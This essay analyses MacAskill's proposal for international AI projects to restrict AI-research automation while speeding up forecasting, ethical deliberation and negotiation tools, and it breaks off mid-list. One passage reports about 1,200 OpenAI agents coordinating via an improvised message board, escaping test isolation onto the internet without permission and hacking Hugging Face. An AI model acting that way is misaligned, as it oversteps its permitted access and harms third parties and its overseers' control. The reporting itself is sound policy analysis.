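# International AI projects and the differential development of forecasting, ethical deliberation and negotiation capabilities

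## The proposal and the ideas behind it

In an international AI project, several governments jointly sponsor and oversee the development of advanced AI. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have proposed many such projects, often because they think one closely supervised developer is safer than a dozen competing ones. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a change to the usual plan. He argued that a joint project should restrict only the most dangerous AI capabilities and deliberately speed up those that help people handle rapid change, such as forecasting, ethical deliberation and negotiation. Differential AI development means influencing the order in which AI capabilities arrive, so that the ones that reduce risk come before the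 ones that create it.

### Technical terms

A developer trains an AI model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Large amounts of compute require many specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The cost and visibility of the chips make compute convenient to regulate, and many proposals include a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which rules apply to a training run.

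Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model without its developer's permission. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can add an ability or restore one that the developer removed. A scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, breaks a task into steps and checks the results, can also get more out of a model. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, recommended both techniques as ways to make useful applications arrive sooner. They work just as well for someone with worse intentions, so what a model can do may still change after training ends.

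Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill sets a high bar, defining it as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans can, more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems can do AI research themselves, so that each generation of models can help to build the next one faster. MacAskill gives the hypothetical example of algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year. MacAskill wants an international project partly because it might be able to slow down during such a period, if only for a few months at a time.

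### Designs for an international project

The designs differ most in how they would treat frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) by anyone outside the project.

MacAskill's own design, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. A group of democracies led by the United States would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, with the United States holding a narrow majority of the votes. The group would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Non-member countries that followed the rules would get a share of the profits.

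MacAskill's Forethought plan contains three different rules for training outside the project. In the summary, members ban all outside frontier training runs. A longer table limits the ban to frontier models "for AI R&D". The draft treaty in the appendix lets members train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the organisation approves and the developer accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research and development. A company could therefore train a very large forecasting model under the treaty's rule but not under the summary's. The treaty's rule is also the one that fits MacAskill's argument about differential development, so it is the better starting point for drafting rules.

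A "CERN for AI" is named after the European particle physics laboratory, which many states fund because none wanted to pay for it alone. The label covers very different institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists several possible aims, from providing computing resources for any large research project to building AI for public goods such as clean energy and medical research. It also mentions the safety argument that frontier development may be easier to secure when a large share of it happens in one place.

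The most detailed version is a European one from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. *Building CERN for AI* estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. EU and EEA states would control it together with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and it would work closely with private companies from the start. Abecassis and colleagues have a related plan for what they call bridge powers, mid-sized economies that would pool chips, researchers and data to compete with American and Chinese developers. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. The AI Safety Project, a more modest proposal in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), would gather researchers to work on reducing AI risks, possibly alongside similar efforts in industry, and would need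 companies to give it access to their models. All of these plans assume that companies outside the projects will keep training frontier models.

At the other extreme, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would require cloud-computing providers to block every outside training run above a compute threshold. They suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the figure in MacAskill's draft treaty, and expected to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. Work on narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could continue outside the facility. They explicitly set aside the question of whether governments would ever agree to this.

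### Differential development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in a 2002 paper. He was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably build any technology that promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories, and with the most destructive technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and potentially the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". With nanotechnology, for instance, defences should be in place before many independent powers can build the weapons. Bostrom's 2019 restatement kept the same structure and put more weight on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently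 ruin its prospects.

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), which goes through Bostrom's text line by line, finds that the definition is easy to state but hard to apply. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first, because it would blunt the retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to speed up included surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny, and superintelligence, on the grounds that it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would put superintelligence on such a list today. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since a ban can be worthwhile even if it won't stop the most determined people. These difficulties are a reason to have independent people regularly re-examine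 which technologies are classified as helpful, and this applies equally to AI capabilities.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt carried the idea over to AI in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They make two distinctions. A policy can speed things up or slow things down, and it can act on applications (what people use AI for) or on paradigms (the underlying ways of building it). Together these give four kinds of differential AI development:

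| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | Build forecasting or negotiation tools earlier than the market would | Hold back AI that designs pathogens |
| **Paradigms** | Invest in agents made from language models and scaffolds, whose steps people can read | Tax or regulate agents trained end to end, whose workings are harder to follow |

The distinction between the rows is blurry, because an application of one generation of AI sometimes becomes the foundation of the next. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus mostly on speeding up applications, which they consider easier and less adversarial than slowing anything down. MacAskill's proposal uses the whole top row, since it holds back one dangerous application, the automation of AI research, and promotes several helpful ones.

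### What MacAskill proposed

MacAskill wants governments to limit AI capabilities that pose major risks, permit those that are generally beneficial, and encourage those that help people deal with the risks from other capabilities.

In MacAskill's Forethought note, the international project has a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at certain kinds of AI. The AI must be able either to meaningfully automate machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. MacAskill singles out AI R&D because the other large dangers seem to follow from it. Without the sudden acceleration that automated research makes possible, people would have more time to learn to control powerful systems and adapt to new technologies, and a small lead over rivals would be less likely to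 become decisive.

MacAskill criticises earlier proposals, "including my own", for usually placing all frontier development under the project, often through a compute threshold alone. Such a blanket restriction blocks the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. This criticism applies to MAGIC and to the summary of the Intelsat plan, but not to the European designs, which are meant for catching up with other developers, not stopping them. MacAskill also overstates the novelty a little in saying that differential AI development is missing from proposals to date. Hausenloy and colleagues devote a section of their paper to it, though they apply it to AI paradigms. Their consortium would develop architectures that are easier to interpret and keep within bounds, and would restrict training by today's opaque methods. The Intelsat plan also includes a line about favouring helpful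 capabilities over dangerous ones. MacAskill adds the proposal to leave large-scale training open to outsiders for most purposes, and to have governments pay for particular capabilities.

"Helpful" has a specific meaning here. It refers to helping governments, companies and the wider society respond to the risks that come with rapid AI progress. MacAskill lists five capabilities:

- forecasting and strategic foresight, including advance notice of what AI itself will soon be able to do;
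- policy analysis and advice, covering which responses are available and what each would lead to;
- ethical deliberation, which takes in both reasoning about new moral questions, such as whether digital minds can be sentient, and quickly aggregating the preferences of far more people than is normally possible;
- assistance with trades and agreements, to find deals that benefit every party, whether the parties are AI companies, governments or a mixture of the two;
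- rapid education and tuition, so that decision-makers and the public can keep up with new technology and with geopolitical change.

MacAskill calls these capabilities "artificial wisdom". Ideally, the world would get narrow superintelligence in these fields, as it already has in chess and Go, before it gets more general or more dangerous systems. Governments could pay for this through grants, prizes or advance promises to buy, or have the international project build the tools itself.

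Most AI systems are easy to place in the scheme. Of the six below, MacAskill's note mentions the bioweapons chatbot, the cancer screener and AI for forecasting. Its categories also clearly cover the research agent and the treaty assistant.

| System | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that carries out machine-learning research on its own | Limit | It automates AI R&D |
| A chatbot that can explain how to manufacture a bioweapon | Limit | One user could cause a catastrophe |
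| A program that screens people for cancer | Permit | It benefits patients and has little bearing on AI risk |
| A system that forecasts when new AI capabilities will arrive | Encourage | It gives decision-makers time to prepare |
| An assistant that searches for treaty terms both sides would accept | Encourage | It can help rivals agree to stop racing |
| A system that automates research into AI safety | Hard case | It reduces risk by doing a form of AI R&D |

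Automated safety research is hard to classify because it could advance both AI safety and AI capabilities. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's Forethought paper includes it among the most promising applications because, if it comes early enough, safety techniques might keep pace with more complex systems. But this work is largely machine-learning research, and a system that can design experiments, train models and interpret the results to make AI safer can probably do much the same to make AI more capable. MacAskill's rule, read literally, would put a large training run for such a system inside the international project. That may be acceptable, since the project could build the system under supervision and publish the safety results, but MacAskill does not discuss the case.

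The monopoly MacAskill proposes would apply only above the compute threshold, so another law would have to cover a chatbot that gave out the same instructions but ran on a smaller model.

MacAskill names two main risks in the approach. The rules might miss some sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and third parties might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for example by fine-tuning it. These problems may prove too difficult, depending on how AI develops, but MacAskill thinks the benefits could well justify a small increase in the danger from harmful capabilities. MacAskill is more guarded in the abstract in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes him as "uncertain" whether the idea is technically feasible. The note opens with a warning that it belongs to a line of research MacAskill does not currently plan to pursue, and that it is closer to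 work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. It is a few pages long and contains no specification for any of the five capabilities, no tests and no budget.

### Where governments and companies stand in December 2026

No international AI project of this kind exists. The nearest things are voluntary commitments, most prominently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the accord's title just means AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though White House statements since then list SpaceX in xAI's place. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

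The accord is one page long. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
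- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though it allows for lawmakers to adopt its measures later. All six signatories are American companies, and each promises to supervise its own models. None of the accord's four layers reserves a capability for a joint project or commits anyone to building a helpful capability, so the accord concerns how safely companies develop AI and has little bearing on the order in which capabilities arrive.

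The September text set no dates, but the companies accepted some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), published three days later, lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes the White House as saying these controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

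## Whether to steer which AI capabilities come first

MacAskill's case for steering AI development needs five premises:

1. Automating AI research and development could make AI progress very fast.
2. Human judgement and institutions will not speed up to match.
3. Better forecasts, moral reasoning and agreements would help people cope.
4. Governments can change the order in which AI capabilities arrive.
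5. The benefit of the helpful capabilities outweighs the added danger of a narrower restriction.

Someone could accept the first four and still prefer a blanket restriction, because only the fifth compares the two kinds of limit.

### Very fast progress

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion could run on software improvements alone, without new chips, because better AI systems in effect enlarge the research workforce. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors.

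Whether the loop speeds up depends largely on diminishing returns, since ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists measure this with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research and *r* is 1.5. Doubling the total effort so far then makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2.8 times as many automated researchers. Because the workforce has more than doubled, the next doubling of effort takes less time. If *r* is below 1, the workforce grows more slowly than the total effort, and progress slows down.

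Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half.

Other constraints might well prevent an explosion. Researchers need compute for experiments. It is unclear whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace beyond 2028, although models now learn a great deal about mathematics and coding from checking their own attempts. Some research tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that the productivity gains from AI are probably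 getting close to the level that would start one but have not yet reached it.

Company figures show how much AI research has been automated. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the research work with no more than general human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that part of the increase at OpenAI may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

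People still supply most of the central ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises data from January to August in which agents rarely did high-level planning.

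More capable agents might not be enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a company that automates a larger share of its research tasks without adding chips spreads the same chips over more work. To sustain the explosion, it also needs more research output from each chip. A government that wants early warning of an explosion should therefore track research output per unit of compute as well as the range of tasks that agents can do.

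Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

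Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research and denies that broad superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed argues in steps:

- Models become good at what they get to practise. For coding, the internet contains the work itself. For most other jobs it contains only writing about the work, which is like trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing any games.
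- Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
- Simulations don't solve the problem, because an isolated system can't tell whether success in the simulation is real. Even in coding, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the submissions that automated graders accept on a well-known benchmark.
- Some of the necessary data comes into existence only when real customers, voters or opponents respond to something.

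AI would therefore have to spread through the economy, slowly and at great expense, before it excelled at most things. Reed infers that policymakers may be paying too much attention to automated AI research.

This argument is more convincing for running a company than for the capabilities MacAskill wants to restrict. An agent doing AI research can make a change, run a test and see whether the model improved, and much of hacking offers similarly quick feedback. Those skills could improve quickly inside a data centre while diplomacy and political judgement lagged behind. Reed lists negotiating with the Houthis among the skills that have no stock of practice material. If Reed is right, the dangerous capabilities will tend to come first, and the helpful ones will need deliberate support, such as records of real negotiations and large sets of forecasting questions with known outcomes.

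MacAskill has become less sure of the first premise too. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which contains the Intelsat plan, he gives more weight than before to the possibility that a software-only explosion will be "relatively muted". He also thinks it more likely than before that companies will solve alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes made him more hesitant about having an international project at all. They weaken the case for a monopoly more than the case for helpful tools, which would also be useful in a slower transition. The premise only has to establish that very fast progress is a serious possibility, and the evidence supports that.

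### Slow institutions

MacAskill's second worry is that technology would speed up while human thinking stayed much as it is. Suppose a legislature takes eighteen months to pass a law while AI progress runs at ten times today's pace. By the time the law passes, AI will have advanced by the equivalent of fifteen years.

The mismatch would vary by field. Chan and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

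*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agrees that institutions are slow but argues that this slows AI's effects as well. It says that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales, and it expects the economic and social transformation to take decades. On this view, the slowness of hospitals, courts and banks gives everyone time to adjust.

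That argument works well for hospitals, courts and banks, but poorly for criminals, who have no procurement rules to follow, and for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research long before they sell it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that did not depend on anyone outside OpenAI adopting the technology. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

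Slow adoption therefore delays the benefits of AI, including the helpful capabilities, more reliably than it delays the harms. A ministry that needs two years to approve new software will need two years to approve a forecasting tool. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want serious institutional reform, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

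### Whether decision-makers act on good advice

Helpful tools reduce risk only if somebody acts differently because of them, and the record with human advice isn't encouraging. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects some of the warnings that governments have already had. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. In the same year, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough by mid-2025 to agree to halt development.

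Perhaps leaders ignore advice that would require them to give something up. Or perhaps the advice was hard to act on, since experts disagree, few have a track record on such questions, and knowing that there is a 10% chance of disaster isn't enough to work out which policy would lower it. AI can help only to the extent that the quality of the advice was the problem. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if a particular policy goes ahead, would at least show a minister what a decision might change. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's Forethought paper suggests that rivals might come to share expectations if they all trusted a system with a strong record. Scher and colleagues are far more pessimistic about AI than MacAskill, but they rely on a similar hope, that leaders will act once they understand the danger.

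Nielsen argues that warnings lead to action when the danger is obvious and falls directly on customers. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and after three of them crashed in the first year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. This process, which Nielsen calls a safety loop, works badly when harm is slow to appear, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. Most catastrophic AI risks have at least one of these features. For problems such as acid rain and the ozone hole, societies had to build arrangements outside the market.

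The three capabilities differ in how much they depend on willing listeners. A negotiation tool depends on them least, because it can offer a deal that each party already prefers to no deal. A forecast has no effect until someone acts on it. Ethical deliberation probably faces the most resistance, since acting on a sound moral argument often requires powerful people to give something up.

Even if these tools are used, they may do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small group gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or let humanity lock in important choices before it is wise enough to make them.

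The third premise is the least certain of the first four, but governments can help make it true. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments write emergency plans in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A forecasting programme should likewise start with a named official who needs the forecasts and an agreed response if a probability passes a stated level. Without these, people will probably admire its reports but not act on them.

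### Changing the order of arrival

The order in which AI capabilities arrive matters because a capability that reduces a risk is most useful if it arrives before the risk does. Chan and colleagues give the example of models becoming able to help with biological weapons before there are adequate safeguards against misuse. They suggest governments consider tax incentives, compute grants, advance market commitments and prizes where companies have too little reason to build something beneficial.

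Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. For the most obviously profitable ones, the room for acceleration may be only weeks or months. For those that are harder to envision or to sell, it may be many months or even years. The Forethought paper describes four ways to use that room:

- collect data for the specific task, and build tests that show which systems do it well;
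- improve existing models with scaffolds and fine-tuning;
- persuade companies and governments to give the application more compute;
- remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a poor interface or distrust among the likely users.

Speeding up work on a capability by a few months can change whether it arrives before or after another. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that AI capable of a new kind of cyberattack will arrive in month 20, and a tool for anticipating such attacks will be ready in month 22. Governments would then face the attacks for two months without the tool. If a grant speeds up the tool by three months, it will be ready in month 19, a month before the attacks can begin.

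The gain disappears easily. If the work on the tool also brings the attack capability forward by six weeks, to the middle of month 18, the attacks still come first. If the tool is ready in month 19 but governments need four months to start using it, they are unprotected until month 23. In general, a speed-up of *s* months reverses the order only if

*s* > *g* + *a* + *k*

where *g* is the original gap, *a* is the time governments take to adopt the tool, and *k* is the number of months by which the work accidentally speeds up the dangerous capability. With a two-month gap, a four-month adoption period and no side effects, the speed-up has to be more than six months. Cutting a month from adoption is worth exactly as much as cutting a month from development, and for a government it may be a good deal cheaper.

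Nobody will know in advance how far apart the tool and the attack capability will arrive. Suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the attack capability to a year after it, and ignore adoption and side effects. Speeding up the tool by three months then has a one-in-eight chance of making it arrive first when it would otherwise have come second. In another three cases out of eight, the tool still comes second, but governments face the attack capability without it for three fewer months. Those months matter more if AI progress has already accelerated, since at ten times the present pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

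#### Why the effort might be futile

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's Forethought appendices give several reasons why attempts at even a modest speed-up might fail. Companies may already be taking the best opportunities. If they aren't, public money may displace private investment that would have come later, leaving the application no further ahead. The reply is that markets can take a year or two to adjust, which may cover the period that matters, and that governments can choose applications with few paying customers.

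Another worry is that later automation will make early work very easy to repeat. A dataset that takes a team a year to assemble today might take future agents an afternoon. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would therefore favour work that AI will be slow to automate, such as anything that needs human participants or experiments on living things. Reed's argument supports this preference, because automated researchers in a data centre couldn't produce records of how real officials used a forecast or how real opponents responded to an offer.

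The work may also become obsolete, as earlier generations of translation software did when deep learning arrived. A scaffold built for one model may be useless with the next. The remedy is to aim for benefits in the near future and invest in things that outlast a particular model, such as good datasets.

These replies are sound, but they exclude many possible projects. They support outcome data, tests and preparation by the eventual users, and they count against a government spending five years building its own forecasting model.

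#### Steering in the wrong direction

Nielsen objects that governments may not know which technologies to speed up. The missile shield is one of several examples. A vaccine protects people, but a government can also withhold it from an enemy, or use it to protect its own side in biological warfare. Brain–computer interfaces might help humans keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments influence over people's minds. Bostrom has warned against developing geoengineering that individuals could use to alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. Well-informed people often tell Nielsen that the answer in such a case is obvious, but they disagree about what it is.

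The same doubt applies to the capabilities MacAskill discusses. An aggressor could use a system that forecasts wars to choose when to attack. Companies that want to fix prices could use an assistant designed to find agreements between governments. Nielsen also notes that differential development shifts power towards technical experts, since it assumes that the solution to problems caused by technology is more technology. A government that depends on AI for forecasts and moral advice will also depend on the people who build and understand it.

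Part of the reply comes from Nielsen, who thinks it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology raises or lowers risk. Long-range predictions about new technologies are harder, but a policy can avoid many of them by looking only a year or two ahead and letting independent assessors remove items from the list. Nielsen also concludes that societies give differential development too little priority because the safety loop fails for so many serious risks. The point about experts has no technical answer, and depends on who controls the tools and who may use them.

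### Whether the benefit is worth the added danger

Speeding up an AI application might speed up AI as a whole and leave people less time to prepare. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this depends on the application. Negotiation tools seem peripheral to AI research. Their success might attract investment to AI or draw talented people away from other AI work, but the net effect is likely to be very small. Automating research in one field is riskier because the methods may carry over to others. A funder of such automation would have to weigh the benefit of having it sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI in general came later.

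The case for advancing forecasting early is harder to judge than the case for negotiation. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes outperform human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, and that skill is also useful for AI research. In the cyberattack example, if the grant also brought the attack capability forward by one month, it would not put the tool ahead, even if the tool were adopted immediately.

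#### The case for a blanket restriction

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that halting progress towards superintelligence is the only acceptable response to the danger. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban research that makes general AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. The halt might last for decades.

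They would rather restrict capabilities directly, as MacAskill proposes, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas anyone can estimate how many operations the training will take. If governments wait until the model is finished and it turns out to be dangerous, they have to control everything people do with it as well as any further training.

The ban on research is a response to how quickly algorithms improve. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and sometimes much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it by a factor of about seven. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's narrower rule, because companies outside the project could keep training very large models for permitted purposes, and the better methods they discovered would also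 help anyone who wanted to build a prohibited model.

Scher and colleagues also answer the suggestion that society should build defences and adapt. Some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that defence is impractical, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may first have time to do great damage. Superintelligence might produce entirely new kinds of weapon. Forecasting a threat accurately is of limited use if no defence against it can be prepared.

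The argument for a halt is weaker on the remedy than on the danger. The draft treaty starts from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into separate claims and finds much less support for two of them, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues do argue for both, but admit that the political will does not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

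The two proposals are closer than the word "blanket" suggests. The draft treaty lets a technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the 10²⁴ limit, although the United States or China could veto them. It also encourages research on specific applications that doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. A tumour detector would easily qualify, but a forecasting or negotiation system might not, because it needs broad knowledge and reasoning. The proposals differ mainly in their default. MacAskill would allow a large training run unless it aimed at a dangerous capability, while Scher and colleagues would forbid it unless the authorities agreed it was safe.

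#### The break-even point

MacAskill is willing to accept a little more danger from harmful capabilities in exchange for the helpful ones. A simple calculation shows how much "a little" could be. Let *p* be the probability of an AI catastrophe under a blanket restriction, *d* the amount that a narrower restriction adds to it, and *h* the fraction of the total risk that the helpful tools remove. Assume that the tools are available only under the narrower restriction, which is then better if

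(*p* + *d*)(1 − *h*) < *p*

The two policies are equally good when *d* = *ph*/(1 − *h*). For illustration, suppose that *p* is 10% and that the tools would remove a fifth of the risk if decision-makers used them.

| Chance that decision-makers use the tools | Average share of risk removed (*h*) | Added danger at which the benefit disappears (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 20% | 2.5 percentage points |
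| One in two | 10% | 1.1 percentage points |
| One in ten | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |

The acceptable danger in the top row is twelve times that in the bottom row. Whether decision-makers listen therefore affects how strict the limit should be, as well as whether the tools are worth funding.

Scher and colleagues would reject the assumption that *p* is 10%, because they expect a blanket restriction to work much better. If a blanket restriction reduced the risk to 2% while the narrower rule left it at 10%, the helpful tools would have to remove four-fifths of the remaining risk for the narrower rule to do as well. It is hard to believe that better forecasts and negotiations could do so much. But a blanket restriction would protect nobody if the major powers refused to sign it. MacAskill expects companies to find the narrower rule more acceptable and other countries to have less reason to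 race. If the narrower rule is the only restriction with a chance of adoption, it should be compared with no restriction at all, and in that case it reduces the danger from harmful capabilities.

Governments can adopt the narrower limit and the support for helpful tools separately, though MacAskill presents them as one package. They can start paying for the tools while still deciding where to set the limit. Collecting forecasting data, building tests for negotiation systems and training officials to use these systems don't require a frontier training run. Much of this work could go ahead even under Scher and colleagues' treaty, which leaves existing models in use and allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on them, with approval needed above 10²² FLOP. If governments support this work separately, the break-even calculation applies only to the extra benefit of letting companies train large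 new models for the helpful tasks.

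## Defining the restricted capability and enforcing the limit

The danger added by a narrower restriction depends on which systems it doesn't cover and whether anyone would notice a violation. An ideal limit would track the danger closely and be easy to measure, but none of the five limits compared here does both.

### Five possible limits

#### MacAskill's double test

Besides the compute threshold, MacAskill's rule has a test of what the AI is for, but the test is worded differently in different parts of Forethought's note, and the versions aren't equivalent. The project's monopoly covers large training runs that aim at the restricted capabilities. A company with a permit would agree not to try to improve the automation of AI R&D. Under the alternative without permits, it would be illegal to make a large model that improves this automation, whatever the company intended.

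The rule should restrict what a model can do, whatever its developer intended, because the danger comes from the model's capabilities and inspectors can't see intentions. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to sell to banks. It isn't aiming at AI research, but an assistant that writes good banking software can probably write training code too. A rule that only banned aiming at AI research would let the company carry on. A limit on capabilities would stop it, but the company might break the law without realising it, so somebody has to test the model before training ends.

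Because the double test applies only above the threshold, its clause about engineered pathogens would miss small biological models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is a ten-millionth of the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty, yet similar tools could be important in developing bioweapons. Most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models, as Pilz and colleagues say, so a compute threshold is reasonable for AI R&D. For biology, drafters need a separate rule with a much lower threshold or no threshold.

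#### Compute alone

A limit on compute alone is the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to count the compute used. At the same threshold, it covers every training run that the double test covers, plus large runs for any other purpose, such as forecasting or medicine. Like the double test, it leaves out small models. It also leaves out abilities that a model gains by reasoning for longer during use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several jurisdictions were based on the assumption that AI would become more capable through pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning.

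Caputo also saw growing evidence that progress in pretraining was stalling. Pretraining has since improved a great deal, at least at OpenAI, but the gap in the rules remains.

#### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would base the rules on how three properties combine:

- autonomy, which means carrying out tasks with many steps, or taking consequential actions, without much human oversight;
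- generality, which means handling a wide range of tasks, including some the developer didn't train the system for;
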